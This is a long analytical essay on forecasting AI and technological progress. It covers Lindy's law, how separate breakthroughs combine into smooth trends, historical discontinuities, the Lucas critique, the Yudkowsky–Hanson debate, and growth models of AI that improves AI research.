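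Deutsch gives the example of an empire that lasts 400 years. In its 200th year, an observer who follows Lindy's law gives it an even chance of lasting another 200 years, and it lasts exactly that long. In its 399th year, another observer puts the chance of collapse within the next year at 1 in 400, and it collapses. The probabilities are accurate across all 400 years, since half of the observers live in the second half of the empire's life. But the probabilities are of little use to the observer in year 399, who may have had other signs of trouble to go by.

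Open problems in mathematics show how ignoring such signs can mislead a forecaster. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so at the start of 2026 it had been open for about 166 years. Lindy's law gives a 1 in 167 chance that somebody would settle it that year. The chance for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then about 27 years old, was 1 in 28. Both were settled that autumn. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening that year would be about 1 in 4,700, but they had a common cause in the rapid improvement of AI at mathematics. That improvement was the most useful evidence available, and a forecast based only on each problem's age left it out.

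Alexander's best argument for the rule is that people who expect a trend to bend often expect it to bend immediately. His examples are United Nations forecasts in which falling birth rates level off from the year of each forecast, solar power forecasts that repeated the same mistake, and the logistic curve that Ge and the Bastanis fitted to METR's data just before much higher scores arrived. These cases show that knowing a trend must end some day is a poor reason to predict that it will end this year, but not how often such forecasts go wrong, because he picked cases that had failed. But the same rule gives even odds that the trend he dates from 2019 will change by about 2033, so a forecast for 2040 has very little support.

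### How new a new paradigm has to be

Some sceptics accept that breakthroughs will come but argue that, because they are unpredictable, advanced AI is far off. They say language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's), so AGI needs a new paradigm and is not worth worrying about yet. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies that this conclusion depends on how new the paradigm must be.

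Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI and today's language models would share a common ancestor. This describes how novel an idea is without requiring anyone to have the idea, which the wheel argument seemed to rule out. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, expects the first AGI to branch off after deep learning but before the transformer. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

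Alexander then applies Lindy's law to each branch. The transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so he takes nine and sixteen years as the median waits for another advance of the same size. The chance of arrival reaches 25 per cent after a third of the median wait (t = T/3), which is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. So even a sceptic of this kind should see a 25 per cent chance of the necessary advance within three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI.

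The figures follow correctly from the formula, but he doesn't mention others that also follow from it. If the chance of arrival is set to 75 per cent, t = 3T, so there is a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer and more than 48 for the next one comparable to deep learning. His list of landmarks contains one such wait, the 43 years between multi-layer perceptrons (an early type of neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010.

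The next idea as important as the transformer might improve robots or cut training costs without supplying whatever language models are missing. If AGI needs one particular idea, or two in succession, the wait is longer than these numbers suggest.

Alexander expects the true wait to be shorter than Lindy's law predicts. He argues that fields usually attract more researchers as the easy discoveries run out, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI will increasingly contribute to the work. These points are sensible but hard to reconcile with the formula. If advances came at roughly constant intervals, the next one would become more likely as time passed, and the long tail would disappear. The argument for a shorter wait therefore depends on some knowledge of how research produces ideas, and Lindy's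 law was meant to work without such knowledge.

He also expects a shorter delay between a paradigm's invention and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the necessary computers now exist. A laboratory willing to bet on a new idea in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of the human brain.

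## How separate breakthroughs can produce a smooth trend

A trend over time already includes the effects of past inventions, so it may consist of the same kind of events that Lindy's law treats as ending a trend. Extending the trend then means forecasting that new inventions will keep arriving at a similar pace. Someone who argues this can accept that progress depends on insights and that some insights change a curve's form. They only have to hold that the next insight will come from the same process that produced the data.

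The reply still needs an explanation of why separate, irregular advances would add up to a smooth trend. There are several, and each works only under certain conditions.

### A series of S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each computing technology, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, followed its own S-curve, and that a new technology took over as the old one neared its limits. Computing as a whole could therefore improve exponentially even though no single technology did so for long.

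In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge and the Bastanis prove a theorem about a simplified version of this idea. They multiply k logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced, at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for three periods. In the middle row, j is a whole number from 0 to k − 1.

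| Period | Lower bound on f(x) | Upper bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | one fifth of the upper bound | e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) |
| jα ≤ x ≤ (j+1)α | (1/20) · e^(−α(k−j)(k−j+1)/2) | e^(−α(k−j)(k−j−1)/2) |
| x ≥ kα | 1/4 | 1 |

So the product grows as e^(kx) at first, rises by large factors until the last midpoint, and can then at most quadruple. With three curves and α = 4, the midpoints are at 4, 8 and 12:

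| x | f(x) | Growth over the next 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 160,000-fold |
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 81,000-fold |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,900-fold |
| 8 | 0.0088 | 56-fold |
| 12 | 0.49 | 2-fold |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.02-fold |

The product grows quickly until the last midpoint, but its relative growth rate falls along the way. For a single logistic curve σ, this rate is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 long before the midpoint, one half at the midpoint and close to zero long after it. The product's rate is the sum of the individual rates, so it starts near 3 and falls by about 1 as each curve levels off. Ge and the Bastanis also note that the base of the exponential shrinks during this phase.

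A logistic curve's growth rate always falls, so the growth rate of any product of logistic curves does too, however the curves are spaced. Such a product cannot reproduce the shortening of METR's doubling time after 2024. The two-part model that Ge and the Bastanis fitted to METR's data can speed up, because it multiplies the base by 1 plus a reasoning term. The theorem's product is also odd as a model of inventions, because every technology contributes its full growth rate long before its midpoint, when perhaps nobody has thought of it.

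Kurzweil's picture fits a different product better. Suppose each technology has no effect until it arrives and then gradually multiplies performance by ten. Then

log₁₀ f(x) = σ(x − α) + σ(x − 2α) + … + σ(x − kα)

With α = 4, the slope of this curve stays within about 15 per cent of its average between the first and last midpoints. On a logarithmic axis the curve looks almost straight, with tenfold growth every 4 units. With α = 8, the slope varies sevenfold and the curve visibly rises in steps. A smooth trend therefore requires each technology to arrive before the previous one has finished improving.

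In the theorem's product, growth slows for a long time before it stops, whereas in the tenfold product it continues at full speed until the last technology is about half exploited, so earlier data contain no sign of whether another will follow. Ge and the Bastanis read METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They find this reasonable after a decade of frequent breakthroughs, but see no guarantee of it, and they think that judging whether another advance on the scale of reasoning models is likely requires knowledge of the field.

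### Averages of sudden changes

Psychologists long believed that practice follows a power law, with the time a task takes falling as a power of the number of attempts. The evidence came mostly from averages over many people. In *The power law repealed: The case for an exponential law of practice* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort analysed individual learning in 40 data sets, which covered 475 people in 24 experiments. An exponential described the individual's learning better than a power law in more than 80 per cent of cases, and averaging had biased the result towards the power law.

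The same paper found this in its own data on how people forget a sensation of balance. When the curves were fitted to each person's data separately, a power law's typical error was 31 per cent larger than an exponential's. When a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible.

To see how averaging does this, suppose a person's remaining error after t units of practice is e^(−rt), and the learning rate r varies between people. If r follows a gamma distribution (a common distribution for positive quantities) with mean 1 and variance q, its density is proportional to r^(1/q − 1) · e^(−r/q). The average error over everyone is then

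∫ e^(−rt) · r^(1/q − 1) · e^(−r/q) dr / (Γ(1/q) · q^(1/q)) = (1 + q·t)^(−1/q)

For large t this is a power law with exponent 1/q, although no individual in the group follows a power law. It belongs to the same family of curves as before, in which changing q can turn a power law into an exponential. Here q measures how much people differ. If q is 1, the average error at t = 10 is 1/11, or 9 per cent. A person with the average learning rate has an error of only 0.005 per cent by then, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the slowest learners.

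Individual curves can also contain sudden changes. Delaney and colleagues reported in 1998 that when people changed strategy during a task, the power law described their improvement better within each strategy than across the whole task. Anderson (1999) mentions Rickard's related argument that the power law holds at best approximately when people change strategies. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that most animals go abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour, and that the gradual learning curve comes from averaging over many animals.

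*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes how sudden individual breakthroughs can produce a smooth average when people learn to sort objects by a hidden rule. Each person may discover the rule suddenly, but at a different time, so the group's score at any point mixes people who have the rule with people who don't. If each person jumps from failure to success at a random time T, the average score at time t is the probability that T is at most t. The shape of the average curve depends only on when people discover the rule, and it would be the same if each of them had found a different rule. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

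Researchers disagree about how often individual learning is abrupt. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, argues that averaging hides how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. But when Harris fitted curves to data from individual rats learning to expect food, the rats often started late and then improved relatively gradually. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepts that the power law was an artefact of averaging. In a clear majority of the tasks it examined, the evidence favoured a "delayed exponential", which also starts with a slow period. Any of these individual curves could produce a smooth average.

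A benchmark score is an average too, usually over hundreds of tasks. An AI may go from failing a task to solving it within a single generation of models while the overall score rises steadily. This smoothing depends on the jumps happening at different times for different reasons. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and an AI has an even chance of being able to solve each one by some date. If the tasks are independent, the score typically deviates from 50 per cent by 3.5 points. If each pair of tasks has a correlation of just 0.1, because the same new method often solves both, the deviation is 16 points, and adding more tasks hardly reduces it. Averaging therefore smooths out narrow advances but not general ones, which are the main subject of the argument about breakthroughs.

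Averages can also mislead when the weakest learners drop out. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that pupils' accuracy on a musical pitch rose from 65.6 per cent at the first attempt to 72.7 per cent at the thirtieth, but only 11.8 per cent of the practice sequences lasted that long. Some of the late gain may have appeared because the pupils who persisted were better from the start. Charts of the best AI models have a similar bias because they leave out methods that stopped improving.

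### Keeping the best of many attempts

Research can also produce a regular trend because it keeps successes and discards failures. In the economist Samuel Kortum's model of this process, researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed distribution, and the state of the art is the best idea so far. Kortum built the model, published in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply.

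Let p be the probability that a single idea is better than x. The probability that n independent ideas all fall short of x is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). Setting this to one half gives np = ln 2, from which we can find the median of the best idea. The result depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly very good ideas become rare:

| Tail | Chance that an idea beats x | Median best of n ideas | If n grows as e^(gt) |
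|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | x^(−θ) | (n / ln 2)^(1/θ) | Exponential progress, at rate g/θ |
| Exponential | e^(−λx) | (ln n + 0.37) / λ | Linear progress, at rate g/λ |

Exponentially growing effort therefore produces exponential progress if the tail is Pareto, but only linear progress if the tail is exponential. If researchers instead try a constant number of ideas each year, progress slows to a power law in the first case and a logarithm in the second. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity has an exponential tail, so the two rows also describe the same search on two different scales. Here too, whether progress counts as linear or exponential can depend on the scale of the vertical axis.

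The model also predicts how often breakthroughs occur. Among n ideas in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, whatever the distribution of their quality. If the total number of ideas tried doubles every year, a new record comes every 17 months on average, and this rate stays constant. Each idea is less likely to set a record than the one before, but the number of ideas tried each year grows fast enough to offset this. Kortum explained the constant rate of patenting in the same way.

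With a Pareto tail, each record multiplies the previous best by a random factor, and the chance that this factor exceeds z is z^(−θ). If θ is 2 and total effort doubles yearly, the best idea improves by a factor of 1.41 a year on average. Half of the records improve on the previous best by a smaller factor than that, but one in a hundred improves on it more than tenfold. Nobody in this model can predict when the next record will come or how large it will be, so the argument's fourth premise is true of each individual breakthrough. The trend is still predictable because the average rate of records and their typical size stay fixed.

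They stay fixed only while the distribution stays the same and effort keeps growing. If the number of ideas tried stops growing exponentially, so does progress, even if researchers are just as inventive as before. A distribution with a maximum gives a third kind of trend, which approaches a ceiling. An insight that opens up a new set of ideas would change the distribution, which the model does not allow for.

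### Better methods that start out worse

A record can also stay smooth when one method replaces another. Suppose the old method's performance grows as e^(at) and the new one's as c·e^(bt), where b is larger than a but c is less than 1. The new method overtakes the old one at

t* = ln(1/c) / (b − a)

If an old method's performance doubles every two years, and a new method starts at 1/32 of that performance but doubles every year, the new method catches up after ten years. The record then bends upwards without a jump, because the two methods perform equally well when they cross.

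Christiano thinks this is what usually happens. In his view, methods that improve faster tend to start off worse. There were many bad cars before there were good ones, for example, and anyone who compared the trends for the old and new methods could estimate when they would cross. An AI system able to transform the world within days would therefore follow others that could do something similar over months. He allows for exceptions, such as a technology with a large fixed cost that makes small versions pointless, but considers them rare.

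The curve may still bend sharply when a new method overtakes the old one. Few people work on the new method while it is worse. Once it is better, money and researchers move to it, and it may improve much faster than its early trend. Someone who extrapolated the two separate trends would then predict the crossing date correctly but underestimate the later slope.

When a new method overtakes an old one, the record stays smooth only if people can use the new method while it is still worse. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case where they could not. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times faster than the best passenger liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could fly at 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, but for years no aeroplane could fly the roughly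 1,600 miles needed. By the time one could, aeroplanes were much faster than ships.

If a new method overtakes the old one at t* but can't compete until a later date u, the record jumps by a factor of e^((b − a)(u − t*)). Intercontinental missiles are a more extreme example, because a missile needs a very high speed to reach another continent. The Soviet Union carried out the first successful test of one, the R-7, in August 1957. Early intercontinental missiles cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. A jump in the record may therefore be predictable if the forecaster follows the new technology as well as the record.

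Yudkowsky rejects the inference from smooth causes to smooth effects. He agrees that one can always find some earlier version and some quantity that changed gradually. There was a nearly critical reactor shortly before Fermi's critical one, but multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have very different consequences. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. He knows of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human intelligence but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

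Yudkowsky also doubts that people will have invested in the earlier versions, because important inventions often come from a part of a field where few people were working. In those cases, nobody had built the slightly worse version that would have made the record smooth. Christiano replies that this happens mainly where little money is at stake. He attributes the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to a large laboratory entering an area where individual programmers had led. He expects heavy spending on every promising route to advanced AI. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has shown that the route will be so well known in advance.

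They agree that a faster method can overtake a slower one gradually but disagree about how often this happens, which is partly a question about the historical record.

### Extrapolating the costs of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the researchers tested extrapolation on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk. Their model says that the logarithm of cost, y, changes every year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n:

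y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Because each year starts from where the last one ended, shocks accumulate. An unexpected fall in cost lowers the whole forecast from then on, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit the next point is expected back on the line. If we estimate μ from m yearly changes and forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ comes from the accumulated shocks and would remain even if we knew μ exactly. The τ²/m comes from errors in estimating μ, which matter more the further we extend the line. Here is the typical error that follows, in multiples of one year's typical shock:

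| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from every possible past date, using only the previous six years of costs (five yearly changes) to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They compared these 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because costs that fall unusually fast one year tend to do so the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the errors. The size of the errors is therefore not an independent test of the model, but their growth over 20 years is a reasonably good one.

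Several of the cost series contain clear breaks, where the rate of improvement changed. Farmer and Lafond did not model or remove these breaks, so the measured forecast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is supported by the fact that errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If rates of improvement changed often, old data would soon become misleading, and forecasts based on a short recent period would do best.

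Such a forecast can be useful but still very uncertain. Solar modules had become about 10 per cent cheaper each year since 1980 and cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond extended this trend to 2030 without needing to know how anyone would make the panels cheaper. Their median forecast was about 15 cents a watt, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction and a 5 per cent chance that the price would be higher than in 2013.

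The result doesn't transfer directly to AI. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and the test covers costs, which are easier to define than ability. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. There is also some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts made more than 11 years ahead.

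Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also less predictable. The typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. METR's long-run trend of 3.6-fold growth a year is a rate of 1.28, well above the 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data. If the relation held that far out, a typical error after one year would be a factor of about 2.7. The time horizon reported in late 2026, about twice what the old trend implied, would then be an ordinary miss and not evidence of a new regime. The relation may well not hold for time horizons, but it suggests that forecasts from a fast trend should have wide error bars.

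Forecasting cost from production instead of time did not remove the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of total units produced. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. If production grows exponentially, the two methods give nearly the same forecast, as explained earlier for power laws over compute.

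The growing errors are evidence against the simplest form of Kortum's model. In that model, a lucky discovery can put the best idea well above its trend, but progress then pauses until the trend catches up, so the typical distance from the trend never grows. Real costs drift further from their old trends as the years pass. Either research effort changes in ways the simple model leaves out, or discoveries alter what researchers can find next.

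### Jumps in historical trends

Grace's essay reports that the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in about 37 technological trends. The researchers extended each past trend and measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. They called a jump large if it equalled more than 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

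Ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. Another five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 more caused jumps of at least 10 years, but in trends too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable. Of the trends, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust jump.

| Large, robust jumps | All trends | Trends with at least one |
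|---|---|---|
| Average number per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| Share of total progress | 14 per cent | 38 per cent |

On these figures, most progress came from smaller steps, and a random trend has only about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next ten years. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested them as examples of sudden progress. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a jump as an upper bound at best. But some of the series go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800, so a rate averaged over the whole period probably understates the risk in a modern trend.

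The counts also depend on the assumed form of each curve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, and none of the jumps in warship size remained in the count.

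Sharp changes in growth rate were more common than large jumps. They occurred in 15 of 38 trends (the essay gives the total as both 37 and 38), and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a jump of some size. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards. After the first superconductor of a new ceramic type appeared in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose from around 30 kelvin to around 125 in two years.

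The survey partly supports Christiano's view. Trends in specific product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Features also jumped more often than measures of overall performance, as we would expect if people work hardest on what they care about most, leaving fewer large gains for a newcomer. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, and computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. Grace rightly cautions that two trends are not many.

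Transatlantic travel supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. A table by AI Impacts (2015) lists six jumps in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. The aeroplane's jump in 1919 equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, and the missile's in 1957 equalled about 500. Both technologies had improved step by step beforehand, but neither could carry a payload across the ocean until it passed a threshold.

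### When breakthroughs do not average out

A trend is smoothest when it contains many breakthroughs of similar size. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, with an average of N per forecast period, and each multiplies performance by the same factor. The logarithm of total progress then has a typical relative error of 1/√N, which is 10 per cent when N is 100 and 50 per cent when N is 4. When N is 1, there is a 37 per cent chance that no breakthrough arrives.

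Progress in language models may depend on fewer breakthroughs than its smooth curves suggest, since the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A trend that depends mainly on two large ideas can look as regular as one built from a hundred small ones, but it gives much less reason to expect a third idea of that size to arrive in time to continue the trend.

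A trend built from many past advances can still jump if one new advance outweighs them all. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If we treat the earlier progress as exponential, that single step equalled more than 5,000 years of it, and no average over earlier explosives could have included it. Nuclear weapons relied on a new physical phenomenon, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so the trend could not start with a small version. This jump was in power per weight. Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although those estimates are very uncertain.

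Breakthroughs can also stop. The Egyptians raised the record height from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century, over five successive pyramids, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, which never had enough passengers or cargo to pay for its size. As with the airspeed record, an observer could not have predicted either stop by counting the recent advances.

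## Modelling the causes of progress instead of the curve

The *Great Eastern*'s accounts would have been a better guide to the size of future ships than the sizes of earlier ones. Anyone who knew that the ship could not fill its cabins had good reason to expect ships to stop growing for a while, even though the trend was upwards. A forecaster who builds a structural model uses this kind of knowledge systematically, describing the causes of a trend and deriving the curve from them instead of fitting it to past data.

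### The Phillips curve

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known case for such models in 1976. Economists had noticed that inflation was higher when unemployment was lower, a relation called the Phillips curve, and it seemed that governments could accept more inflation in exchange for less unemployment. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains why the relation broke down. The data came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted.

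A standard textbook equation shows the mechanism. Let π be inflation, πₑ the inflation that people expect, u unemployment, and u* the unemployment rate at which inflation turns out as expected:

π = πₑ + b·(u* − u)

Suppose b is 0.5, u* is 5 per cent and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. While those expectations hold, the data lie on a straight line, on which 3 per cent unemployment goes with 3 per cent inflation. A government that then holds unemployment at 3 per cent gets 3 per cent inflation in the first year, as the line predicts. But if people come to expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's, inflation rises to 4 per cent in the second year, 5 per cent in the third, and another point every year after that. More data from the earlier period would not have helped predict this rise, because expectations did not change during that period.

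Lucas proposed building forecasts on things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In the equation, b and u* stay the same while the relation between inflation and unemployment shifts. Economists call these deeper descriptions microfoundations. The critique supports the third premise of the argument about breakthroughs, but Lucas took it as a reason to build better models, not to give up on modelling.

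### No single law of growth

Yudkowsky applied this to the question of what happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI. He collected historical cases that might bear on it, and their curves have different forms:

- Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program roughly linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.
- Intel spent exponentially more on research, and the speed of its chips also grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the spending.
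- Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
- The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, while yearly progress in many fields, he suspects, stays about constant.

He concludes that nobody should expect one law of growth to cover them all. He also rejects counting how many past cases were exponential, as if the next case were drawn at random from them. Most of these processes behaved quite regularly, which suggests that each curve reflects its own causes. A good model would be compatible with all of the cases. For chess, it would calculate playing strength from computing power and the hours programmers spend on the software, instead of from the date.

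Yudkowsky accepts much of the argument about breakthroughs, including that progress can follow curves of different forms, but he does not accept the conclusion that progress cannot be modelled. He says that people who call everything unknowable may be predicting less well than they could.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law. Kurzweil had drawn a graph in which the law continued at its old rate even after a cheap computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked him about this, Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend.

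Suppose chip speeds double with every 18 months of the researchers' working time, and the researchers are programs that run on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. All the doublings together take

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

after which the equation gives infinite speed. A continuous version shows what happened to the curve's form. Let v be chip speed (starting at 1), t calendar time, and s the time the researchers experience, so that v = e^(ks). Human researchers experience time at a constant rate, s = t, and chip speed grows as the exponential e^(kt). For researchers who run on the chips, s increases at the rate v, so

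dv/dt = k·v²

v = 1 / (1 − kt)

This is a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity at t = 1/k. With a doubling time of 18 months, k is 0.0385 a month and 1/k is 26 months. That is ten months earlier than in the first version because these researchers get faster continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish before they upgrade.

This hyperbola follows from the old exponential and one new assumption about who does the research. Nobody could find it by fitting a curve to past chip speeds, because the researchers' own speed never changed in those data.

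Yudkowsky does not believe the numbers, because chip speeds have physical limits and some research has to wait for factories and experiments. He claims only that the new trend should lie well above the old one. As an extreme case, he imagines minds that think a million times faster than people, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to predict that such minds would still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

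One objection is that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers speed up. Yudkowsky replies that any regular increase in difficulty steep enough to prevent the acceleration would also have made past progress slower than it was. But human effort grew over that period, which could have hidden a steep increase in difficulty. Whether his reply works depends on how fast effort grew compared with chip speeds.

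### Hanson's reply

Hanson distrusted explanations of this sort. "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms", he wrote in the 2008 debate. He wanted people to test new concepts on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to distant ones. Nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip, although anyone can count its transistors.

Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. In experiments, people who imagine in detail how they will do their Christmas shopping predict when they will finish less accurately than people who recall when they finished last year. For AI, Hanson compared earlier changes in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that the next change would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

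Yudkowsky answered that this year's Christmas shopping is very like last year's, while AI that improves AI differs from farming and industry more than farming and industry differ from each other. People also choose different past records, or reference classes, to predict from. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used economic revolutions, and an online commenter used prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky sees ways to test competing causal models against evidence, but he knows of no way to settle a dispute between reference classes. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

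Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on method than this suggests, since Hanson had a causal model too. It described an economy of software copies of human brains but left out faster or better-designed minds. Hanson told Yudkowsky that every model leaves something out, and that leaving something out does not mean it is negligible. His demand for testing models on familiar cases still seems right, and more recent models partly meet it by starting from an equation that economists had already applied to ordinary industries.

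### An equation for research progress

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it as the starting point for models of AI that improves itself:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is how fast technology improves.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of technology |
| L | The number of researchers |
| δ | The productivity of each researcher |
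| λ, at most 1 | The effect of adding researchers; below 1, they duplicate each other's work or lose time to coordination |
| β, above 0 | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |

If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.68. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth once technology has quadrupled.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). With a constant number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, and progress slows to a power law. If the number of researchers instead grows at a rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate

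g = λn/β

With λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and 4 per cent more researchers every year, technology improves by 6 per cent a year. Someone who fitted a curve to the result would find a reliable exponential. As in Kortum's model, growth would fade if hiring stopped, but data collected while hiring continued could not show this.

Now let AI do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of compute that runs it, so that the effective number of researchers is C·A. Putting this in place of L gives

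dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

We call the new exponent r. In the next table, compute stays fixed and every case starts at a growth rate that would triple efficiency in a year.

| r | Type of growth | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Fading | 2.8-fold | 80-fold |
| 1.0 | Exponential | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| 1.1 | Explosive, infinite after 9.1 years | 3.2-fold | 2,900-fold |
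| 1.2 | Explosive, infinite after 4.6 years | 3.5-fold | No finite value |

When r is above 1, the blow-up occurs at time 1/((r − 1)·g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Early data hardly distinguish the cases, as with logistic and exponential curves. Measurements after one year would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to show which row applied.

But the equation also implies that growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, which forecasters can check before AI does any of the research. The ratio λ/β equals g/n, the growth rate of technology under human researchers divided by the growth rate of their effort. Forecasters can also use this ratio to assess Yudkowsky's reply about difficulty. By his account, chip speeds doubled faster than spending on them, so λ/β was above 1 and his reply holds for chips. It would fail in a field where effort grew faster than results.

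Ord points out that this is strictly a model of AI labour getting cheaper, not of AI getting more intelligent. It may therefore understate what is possible, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* drops the assumption that the exponents are constant. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress in AI software keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

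- the return to research, which is the ratio g/n again, with n now the growth of all research effort, including compute for experiments;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability rises when the software becomes more efficient.

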